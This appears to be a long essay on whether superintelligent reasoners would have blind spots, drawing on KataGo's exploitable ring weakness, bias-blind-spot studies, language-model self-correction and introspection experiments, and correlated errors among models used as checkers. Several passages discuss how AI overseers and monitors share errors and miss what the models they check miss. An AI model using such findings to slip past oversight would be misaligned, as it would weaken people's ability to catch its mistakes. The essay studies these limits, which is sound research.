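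Chomp is played on a grid, like a bar of chocolate, whose top-left square is poisoned. Players take turns removing a square along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned square loses. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. In the recorded games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the program found a winning move whenever there was one.

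This strategy doesn't work on 9×10 and 10×11 boards, where the program chose a losing opening in all 60 games at each size. People can prove that a winning opening exists without knowing what it is. If the second player could always win, they would have a winning reply even when the first player took only the bottom-right square. But any reply would also remove that square, so the first player could have opened with it and won. Someone who knows this proof but not the winning opening knows what they haven't found, while the program has only its estimates, which can be wrong without warning.

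After Kong and colleagues added the solver's answers to its training, the program played all 60 games perfectly on the 10×11 Chomp board. But it found a best move in only 29 of 35 randomly chosen positions, so it was closer to being a champion than an expert. On the 9×10 board it played 34 of 60 games perfectly. In Connect Four it still played none perfectly, although it chose best moves more often than before. This remedy also requires somebody to have the right answers already, so it would not be available to a superintelligence working on questions that nobody else could answer.

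### Learning from a defeat

KataGo's network does not change between updates, so it will lose to the same trick in its thousandth game as in its first. A person who lost a large ring of stones would replay the game to find out why and count more carefully next time. A more general reasoner could do the same, or read the research. If a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation, a superintelligence presumably could too.

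This is a good reason not to treat KataGo as a small superintelligence. KataGo shows that a system can be superhuman in one field and still have simple blind spots there, but it provides little evidence about a system that can examine its own failures in words. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating a program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

However, something has to prompt reflection. In Go, the capture of a ring is impossible to miss. The forecaster whose warnings cause bank failures gets no such signal, because its predictions keep coming true. Even in Go, the signal came late. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo to practise and analyse their games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited either weakness until they trained an opponent to defeat the program.

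KataGo can partly correct its initial evaluation of a position by searching, but the search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network evaluates a ring of stones as safe now, it will probably do the same ten moves later. Increasing the search from 4,096 visits to 10 million, a factor of about 2,400, reduced the adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%. A general reasoner would have other ways to check its judgment, such as counting liberties one by one, but it would first have to suspect that the judgment was wrong.

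A superintelligence would also have to draw the right lesson from its losses. KataGo's later networks learned to handle the kinds of ring that had beaten earlier networks, but not the next kind. People do better here because they can apply one rule, "count the ring's liberties", to every ring. But people do not always find the general rule either. Someone can lose at Nim for years without discovering that the winning strategy uses binary numbers.

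### Intelligence that does not fit on one scale

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that we should expect such failures even from the most capable AI systems. It describes intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, the paper rejects the idea of a single scale that runs from simple programs through humans to superintelligence.

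They call human intelligence familiar and AI "strange intelligence", because AI combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. For example, we cannot rank KataGo, the ring adversary and the amateur from weakest to strongest, even though they play a single game with a clear winner every time.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. Optical illusions make people see equal lines as unequal, and nobody concludes that people are unintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also discuss image-recognition programs that mislabel pictures after changes too small for people to see. Some researchers have found that these programs respond consistently to real features of the pictures, so the programs may be using a different method from ours rather than simply malfunctioning.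 This defence does not help KataGo much. A program can have its own way of classifying a picture, but when KataGo loses a ring of stones that it could have saved, it is wrong by the rules of Go.

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, a more capable reasoner may lack some abilities of a less capable one and make mistakes that the other would avoid. This makes it more likely that superintelligence would move blind spots rather than remove them, although it does not prove that every reasoner must have them. A superintelligence should have fewer such gaps than today's programs, but they doubt that AI will reach that level. They expect systems with extraordinary strengths and some lasting weaknesses.

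Even a few gaps can matter a lot if an opponent looks for them. Wu estimated that large rings of the dangerous kind arise naturally in fewer than one Go game in 1,000, but KataGo built one in nearly every game against the ring adversary.

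## How well people and language models detect their own errors

A reasoner that could examine its own workings might find a weakness before an opponent did. Raye holds that no intelligence can do this completely, because none can fully audit why it reached its conclusions. A common argument for this view is that no part of a system can represent the whole.

### What a program can know about itself

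That argument is too strong, because a program can contain all of its own code. The trick also works in English:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Some instructions, when followed, produce a copy of themselves. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version of this result, now called the recursion theorem. It says that for anything a computer can do with a program's text, there is a program that does it with its own text. For example, a program can count its own lines or search them for a known kind of mistake.

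But a program's next step also depends on the contents of its memory. Suppose a machine has 10 bits of memory and uses 4 of them to record the state of all 10. The memory has 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible states, but the record has only 2⁴ (16). On average, 64 states share each record, so the machine cannot tell from the record which of them it is in. A larger record would help, but a record that differed for every state would need all 10 bits, leaving no room for anything else. The same limit applies to any reasoner with finite memory, however intelligent.

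In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system changes.

The word "present" matters because a computer can save its entire memory to a separate disk and examine the copy later. By then, the copy describes an earlier state, and it doesn't include the disk.

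A later paper by Breuer (1996), *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, describes a mistake that could follow. In quantum mechanics, a system may be in a combination of states that interfere with each other, or in a statistical mixture without interference. A measuring apparatus cannot determine which of these describes the joint system of itself and the thing it measures, and it may systematically mistake an interfering combination for a mixture. An apparatus that relied only on its own measurements would have a blind spot there, but a physicist who knows the theorem can allow for it.

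An audit rarely needs this much detail. An accountant who wants to know why a payment went to the wrong customer does not need the position of every electron in the bank's computers. The counting argument proves that a reasoner's record of itself has gaps, and a superintelligence could know this, but the argument does not prove that any of the gaps hides an error. We have to test reasoners to find out whether they miss their own errors in practice.

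### Seeing bias in other people

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight common biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

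Stanford students may really be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. On average, they rated their own bias at 5.05 and their classmates' at 5.85. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport rated themselves as less biased than the other people travelling that day. Dividing the average gap by how much it varied between participants gives effect sizes of about 1.7, 0.9 and 0.4 for the three surveys. The first two are large by the usual standards of psychology, though the samples were small.

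These surveys show that a group as a whole rated itself too favourably, since its members cannot all be less biased than the group's average. They cannot show that any particular person was wrong, because some people are less biased than average.

The second survey also asked about procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. People usually notice these failings, at least afterwards. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on the three combined, although the difference could easily have been due to chance. This suggests that people overlook a bias in themselves when it leaves no noticeable trace. However, the biases people were least likely to notice also tended to be the most embarrassing, so Pronin and colleagues could not fully separate failing to see a bias from not wanting to admit it.

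In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average read a description of how this tendency could have affected their ratings. They insisted that the ratings were accurate and objective. Knowing about the bias was not enough for them to recognize it in the ratings they had just given.

A later explanation is that people use different evidence when looking for bias in themselves and in others. In a 2007 study by Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler, participants said they had relied more on introspection when judging themselves, and more on how people generally behave when judging others. Someone who favours a friend in a competition may search their thoughts and find only sincere admiration for the friend's work, but an observer who sees them vote for friends year after year has better evidence of whether they are biased.

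### Whether intelligence helps people

In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether more able people have a smaller bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. They used classic errors of reasoning, such as ignoring how common something is when estimating its probability. According to the summary in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022), people who scored higher on several measures, including college admission tests and a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, showed a larger blind spot. But when West and his colleagues tested for the biases themselves, the more able participants were generally no less biased.

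In 2015, however, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues found no relation between the blind spot and verbal test scores, and a small negative one with mathematics scores. They studied mostly social biases, such as favouritism towards one's own group, which may explain why their results differ from the earlier study's. Both studies relied on self-reported scores, and people who exaggerate their scores may also exaggerate their objectivity.

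The basic effect has held up better. Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated results from the 2002 paper in preregistered experiments. Mandel and colleagues found the effect again in two experiments with 1,057 people and 18 biases, but they doubt that it is mainly a failure of self-knowledge. Participants in such studies read that people tend to show some bias before they rate the average person. Those who rate the average person as biased may be accepting what the researchers told them, and they can accept it without concluding that they are biased too. This explanation received the most support of the three that Mandel and colleagues tested.

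It probably isn't the whole explanation. Students who read that people procrastinate had just as much reason to attribute procrastination to their classmates, yet they rated themselves no better than their classmates. Still, the way researchers ask the question may account for some of the measured gap.

If West and his colleagues were right that intelligence does nothing to reduce the bias blind spot among students, very little would follow for a superintelligence, because the students differ from one another far less than any of them would differ from it. Similarly, height does not predict which adults can touch a ceiling four metres high, because none of them can, but a person three metres tall could. Because the gap between students and a superintelligence is so large, we also could not rely on a favourable trend among students to continue.

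The students also all have human brains and examine them only by introspection. A reasoner that could inspect its own code would have a method the students lacked. However, the evidence does count against the assumption that people who reason better automatically see their own biases better.

### Correcting one's own sentences

Language models allow a cleaner test because researchers can put exactly the same error in someone else's words or in the model's own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) did this with questions ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and suggests that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the researcher inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues.

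Tsui measures the gap as

1 − (success rate on its own errors) / (success rate on the user's errors).

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the user made the error, and in 20% when the same error appears as its own, the relative drop in accuracy is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The average drop was 64.5% across 14 models that did not reason at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4, a more capable commercial model from 2025, still had a drop of 41.4%.

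The models had the knowledge to correct these errors. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3% on average. A likely cause of the gap is that most training examples show polished answers. In five ordinary training sets, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained a small model on 5,306 examples of that kind of reasoning, its gap fell by 76.0%. The model became better at correcting mathematical mistakes even though nearly all the examples were about other subjects.

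Reasoning models had little or no gap between how well they did on their own errors and on the user's, and some did slightly better on their own. One of the smaller reasoning models still had a gap of 49% on the trivial questions. The leading models now usually reason before answering, so this weakness in its original form may already have mostly disappeared.

A model that corrects itself after the word "Wait" already had what it needed to detect the error and failed to use it, so this failure was also not quite a blind spot. Tsui therefore also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors were presented as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest are better candidates for real blind spots, but we can't tell how many the models missed because they lacked the necessary knowledge and how many they missed despite having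 it.

### What a model can report about its own processing

To correct an answer, a model only has to read it. To audit its reasoning, it would also have to report what led to the answer. Such reports are hard to check because a model can learn from human writing how people describe their thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made them easier to check by putting a known "thought" into the model.

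At each step, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text that expressed a concept, such as text written entirely in capitals, and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. He added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In a successful trial, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the concept.

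Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and location. They were the most capable models tested and generally did best, but results also depended on how Anthropic had trained each model to behave. Some older models did better in versions trained not to refuse requests. Lindsey stresses that the models still failed most of the time. Even in successful trials, he could confirm only that the model had detected and named the concept. If it also said the thought felt unusually intense, it may have made that up.

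Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how such self-knowledge can go wrong. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it was out of place, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model answered that it was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, it answered that the word was intentional. The model had apparently based its answer on its earlier internal state, which is the right evidence to use, but Lindsey had altered that state.

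*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), by another Anthropic team, investigates which parts of its internal state a model can report. The team looked for patterns of activations that make a model more likely, on average over 1,000 texts, to say a particular word immediately or later. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at any moment. Together, the patterns make up a part of the internal state that the team calls the J-space.

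For a typical concept, only 6 to 7% of the variation in the model's representation lay in the J-space, but that part largely determined the model's answers. In one experiment, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and then changed its activations to replace that item with another. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they changed only the J-space part, but in only 5% when they changed the rest instead.

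A model can use information that it reports incorrectly. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. A bias that worked like the model's command of Spanish could shape what the model wrote without the model being able to report it correctly, much as people apparently find no bias when they look inward.

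These results are also encouraging for self-auditing. The J-space takes part in deliberate reasoning, so what a model can report is often relevant to its conclusions. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model first represented "spider" in the J-space without outputting the word. When the team replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from eight to six. In a larger set of two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5, a small model, and in 70% for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

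A model can also bring some information into the J-space when it needs to. When it continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it must track how many characters fit on a line, but that number doesn't appear in the J-space. If someone asks for the width, the number appears there and the model can report it. Nobody has shown that a model can bring the causes of its mistakes into the J-space and report them in the same way.

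Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache wrote an outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), but they had exchanged questions with Anthropic while it was still revising its report, partly in response to them. The method is also approximate and finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one.

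A superintelligence could save its activations and analyse them with tools like these, and probably with much better ones, instead of relying on introspection. This would reveal many processes that it could not report directly, and so shrink this kind of blind spot. But it would still have to decide which of its billions of activations to investigate.

### Knowing how often one is wrong

A reasoner that cannot find its errors may still be able to estimate how many it makes. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence in each, and about 90 are right, it is well calibrated. Its confidence levels correctly indicate that about ten answers are wrong but not which ones, just as an author can expect a mistake somewhere in a book without knowing where it is.

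In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. But OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a standard set of exam questions before the training that turned it into an assistant, and noticeably less so afterwards. Those models are several generations old and companies have changed their training since, so these results are weak evidence about how well calibrated today's models are.

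Even perfect overall calibration can hide a blind spot. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, each with 90% confidence. It gets all 100 chemistry questions right but only 80 of the 100 law questions. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, but it is overconfident about law. This shows up only if someone thinks to score the two subjects separately. KataGo's estimates could also be accurate in ordinary games but badly wrong about rings of stones.

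### Random errors and systematic ones

A person or model can find random errors without knowing the right answer by doing the problem again. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. Ann gives 7 half the time and 13 the other half, while Bob always gives 13. Each is off by 3 every time. If Ann answers several times, she will see that her answers disagree, and the average of many answers will be close to 10. Bob will become more confident in 13 because he gets the same answer each time.

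Statisticians split the average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the truth, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Ann's and Bob's errors both equal 9, but Ann's is all variance and Bob's is all bias. A reasoner can detect variance by comparing its own answers, so its blind spots are more likely to come from bias.

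Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the systematic and random parts of language models' errors, usually asking each question at least 30 times. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on scientific questions, programming and other tasks. The more steps of reasoning or action a model took, the larger the random share of its error. They also split a model's answers to the same question into those with longer and shorter reasoning. Errors were more random in the longer group, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

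Researchers compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Larger models can have smaller blind spots on easy questions even when a larger share of their error is systematic. For example, if a small model has 20 units of error, half of them systematic, and a large one has 2 units, 80% of them systematic, then systematic error has fallen from 10 units to 1.6. In the Qwen3 models, systematic error fell with size at a similar rate for easy and hard questions. This is some of the most direct evidence that greater ability shrinks blind spots.

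However, the totals do not show whether new errors appeared. If a larger model avoids 30 of a smaller model's consistent mistakes but makes 5 new ones, its systematic error may be lower even though part of the blind spot has moved. Detecting the new errors would require comparing the models question by question.

Hägele and colleagues also collected 320 answers to each scientific question from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, as expected in theory, and the bias stayed the same. Suppose a model starts with 75 units of variance and 25 of squared bias. Averaging 32 answers leaves about 2 units of variance and 25 of squared bias, so the total error falls by almost three quarters, but more than 90% of the remaining error is systematic. A superintelligence could average far more answers. It would be right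 much more often, but when it was wrong, its answers would nearly always agree.

All of these tests used tasks with a known target, and the researchers believed that the models' training had pursued roughly the right goals. Hägele and colleagues warn that if the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. Similarly, if a teacher marks exams with a faulty answer key, the best student will repeat its errors every time, while a weak student will sometimes give the correct answer because they failed to learn the key.

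## Whether a second observer can cover the gap

If a reasoner makes the same mistake every time, repeating the work only makes the reasoner more confident. Another reasoner might notice the mistake but would presumably make other mistakes of its own. According to a theory from the 1970s and 1980s, every observer misses something, including one who watches other observers.

### Observing an observer

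In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, the physicist Heinz von Foerster (1979) said of the blind spot in human vision, "we do not see that we do not see." He called this a second-order deficiency and thought it needed a second-order remedy, in which people study how they observe as well as what they observe. Like Haraway after him, he rejected the ideal of a description that leaves out the observer.

Von Foerster also doubted that a blind spot must eventually cause a visible failure. The historian Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists make major changes to their theories when the old ones begin to fail. He answered that Copernicus put the Sun at the centre when the Earth-centred system was predicting the planets' motions more accurately than ever.

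The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann turned von Foerster's remark into a general theory of knowledge. Christis (2001), in *Luhmann's theory of knowledge*, explains the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To observe something is to pick it out by means of a distinction. Someone who sees a chair distinguishes it from a table.
2. The observation picks out the chair. It does not pick out the distinction between chairs and tables.
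3. A second observer can pick out that distinction, and so can the first observer later on.
4. But the second observation also uses a distinction, which it cannot pick out at the same time.
5. So every observation has a blind spot, including observations of other people's blind spots.

Suppose an engineer sorts dams into risky ones and safe ones. Luhmann preferred to distinguish risk, which is possible harm from one's own decision, from danger, which is possible harm from elsewhere. A sociologist using this distinction will notice that a dam is a risk for the company that built it and a danger for the town below. The engineer's categories leave this out. The sociologist may also overlook something, such as the company's employees who live in the town. A third observer could point them out, using another distinction.

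*On Second-Order Observation and Genuine Pretending* (2017) gives peer review and credit-rating agencies as everyday examples of observing observers. An investor who relies on a credit rating sees how the agency judges a bond and may never examine the bond itself.

### Whether the second observer's gap matters

Luhmann's argument seems to prove that blind spots can only move, though a blind spot in his sense need not be an error. The engineer may be right about which dams are likely to break without having considered who decided to build them.

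Christis compares concepts to different maps of the same area. A road map leaves out the vegetation, yet it can be right about every road. Luhmann sometimes concluded that the outside world remains unknown to us because our distinctions are our own constructions. Christis replies that concepts are tools for dealing with the world rather than barriers in front of it. We can always draw another map, so we can never describe the world completely, but we can still know it. This seems right, because a map that omits the trees doesn't mislead a driver the way a map showing a nonexistent bridge would.

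The words "at the same time" in step 4 also matter. Ann cannot check her wooden ruler against itself, but Bob can check it with his steel tape, and Ann can check his tape with her ruler. If the ruler and the tape disagree, Ann and Bob know that at least one is wrong, and a third instrument may show which. Every measurement relies on something nobody is checking at that moment, but that doesn't mean anything goes unchecked forever.

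Ann and Bob can therefore catch each other's errors if those errors differ. If a factory copied both instruments from the same faulty original, their readings will match and both be wrong. We cannot tell from Luhmann's argument how often this happens.

### Groups of superintelligences

Raye argues that several superintelligences could not cover one another's blind spots, because "they are all objects in the world they are reasoning about". That premise is true of any group, and results such as Wolpert's overseer argument apply to groups as much as to single reasoners. These results support the claim that a group has some gap, but not the much stronger claim that it has the same gaps as its members.

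Suppose three superintelligences make the following errors, which none of them can detect alone:

| Reasoner | Errors |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 |
| Second | 3, 4, 5 |
| Third | 3, 5, 6 |

If the two observers share their conclusions and always recognize the right one, only error 3 remains. Raye's argument shows at most that there will always be something like error 3. It gives no reason to think that the other five would remain, or that error 3 would be important.

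However, the group may not recognize the right conclusion. If the three reasoners vote, error 5 also remains, because two of them make it and outvote the first. A group can even have gaps that none of its members had. For example, Ann may leave a report's figures to Bob while Bob assumes that Ann has checked them, so both miss a mistake that either would have found alone.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

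Suppose a document contains 1,000 mistakes and two checkers each miss 10% of them. If the second checker's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of the 100 mistakes the first one missed, so 10 get past both. If it instead misses 60 of those 100, six times as many get past both, even though each checker still misses only 10% of all the mistakes.

More checkers may not help much. One way to get the 6% figure is to suppose that 5.8% of the mistakes are invisible to every checker, and that each checker also misses about 4.4% of the rest at random. The share that everybody misses is then:

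| Number of checkers | Independent misses | Partly shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.8% |

The overlap also makes people too confident if they assume the checkers are independent. Suppose half of 1,000 short reports contain one serious mistake, and the checkers never raise a false alarm. With independent checkers, 505 reports pass both checks and 5 of them (about 1%) are faulty. With the 60% overlap, 530 pass and 30 of them (nearly 6%) are faulty. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the share of passing reports that are faulty by a factor of almost six.

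### How alike language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice.

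This 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so unlike the 60% in the arithmetic above, it does not measure how often one model misses what another has missed. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Still, one Google model and one model from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

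They also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Its basic form is

similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If their results instead match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, so the second model misses 55% of the questions the first missed. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigned to each answer.

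Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Faulty answer keys might explain some of it. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. As models get better, such questions account for a larger share of their remaining errors.

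A pair of models with more similar errors can still miss fewer mistakes together. Suppose two weak models each miss 40% of mistakes, and the second misses half of what the first missed. Together they miss 20%. If two stronger models each miss 10%, and the second misses 80% of what the first missed, together they miss 8%. But the second strong model catches only a fifth of what the first missed, compared with half for the second weak model.

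Newer models still share errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all of them were wrong on 16 of 480 questions from mostly easy tests and on 6 of 200 harder ones, about 3% in each case. Because these counts are small, the true rate for the harder questions could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%. But the observed rate was far higher than the average overlap between pairs of models had predicted, even with only one model from each company. The paper compares this to bundles of loans, where a formula that uses only the average correlation between two loans can greatly underestimate the chance that nearly all of them default together.

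A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the best model.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems for the paper's claim that the group collectively knew the answers, because if 15 people guess at random on questions with four options, at least one of them will be right almost 99% of the time.

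### Why copies add little

For numerical estimates, we can calculate how much a group gains by averaging. Suppose that n reasoners make equally large errors, which average out to zero over many questions, and that the correlation between any two reasoners' errors is r. The average squared error of their joint estimate, as a fraction of a single reasoner's, is

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

Ten reasoners reduce the error by 90% if r is 0 and not at all if r is 1. For any r in between, the fraction of the error that remains never falls below r, however many reasoners there are.

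*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured these correlations for 15 small models making rough estimates of unknown quantities. On its main set of questions, the correlation was 0.91 between two attempts by the same model and 0.59 between attempts by two different models. According to the formula, averaging ten copies of one model would reduce the squared error by only about 8%, and no number of copies could reduce it by more than 9%. Averaging ten different models would reduce it by 37%. An audit suggested that mistakes in the answer key were not the main reason for the shared errors.

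It is less clear what makes models differ. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same design made somewhat more similar errors. In the study of rough estimates, models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than unrelated ones. A second model from another company may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three forecasters would reduce the squared error by about 15%. Earlier research cited in the paper puts the correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, averaging three would reduce the squared error by 53%, though the comparison is rough because the human figures come from different studies. But forecasting errors can be correlated without any blind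 spot. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by the same amount.

Copies of one system can check each other better if they work in different ways. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) asked models to translate descriptions of what a program should do into precise logical statements. If two translations agree, a user may assume that both are correct. When two translations into the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on one set of problems and 10.1% on another. When the translations used two different languages, these figures fell to 21.9% and 5.7%, which is only a small improvement on the first set.

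*Diversifying AI* (2023) studied chess with a group of AlphaZero players that differed in style, and looked for what it called diversity bonuses. For example, if one player can solve puzzles 1 to 6 and another can solve puzzles 4 to 9, together they can solve all nine. Chess suits this approach because a team can often test a proposed move by playing on from it.

A superintelligence could give its copies different training data, methods and starting assumptions, which should remove many errors that identical copies would share. But it would still have to decide how the copies should differ, and it might give all of them an assumption it had never questioned.

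### When a weaker observer can help

A weaker observer can catch a stronger one's error if it has better evidence on that point or makes different mistakes. A guard at a dam may see a crack where there is no sensor, and amateurs can see that KataGo is about to lose a ring of stones.

Goel and colleagues measured how far small language models could cover the gaps in larger ones. They paired small models, trained for particular tasks, with larger models. After training on the correct answers, the larger models got an average of 86.3% of new questions right. Adding the questions that only the small models got right raises the figure to 89.2%. The small models gave the right answer to about a fifth of the questions that the larger ones still got wrong, though some may have been lucky guesses. When the larger models learned from the small models' answers instead, they gained most on tasks where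 the two made different mistakes.

Checking a solution may also require less ability than finding one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gave smaller models specialized instructions, each for a narrow kind of check, and some then judged proofs nearly as well as leading models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper concludes that the smaller models had lacked the right checking strategy more than mathematical ability. Such instructions would not help a checker that could not understand the proof's concepts.

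Even when a weaker observer is right, the stronger one may have good reason to ignore it. Suppose a strong observer gets 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, a weak one gets 200 wrong, and their errors are independent. The weak observer will be right on 8 of the strong one's 10 errors, but wrong on 198 of the 990 questions the strong one got right. They will disagree on 206 questions, and the strong observer will be right on 198 of them, or 96%.

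The strong reasoner would have 200 errors instead of 10 if it always adopted the second observer's answer, and would keep all 10 if it ignored every disagreement. It could do better by re-examining the 206 disputed answers, which include 8 of its 10 errors. But if it re-examines them in the same way as before, it will probably reach the same conclusions.

The weaker observer therefore has to give a reason that the stronger one can check by other means. A stronger Go player can easily dismiss an amateur who says a ring of stones looks unsafe. But if the amateur says the ring has two liberties left and the group inside it has three, the player can count them.
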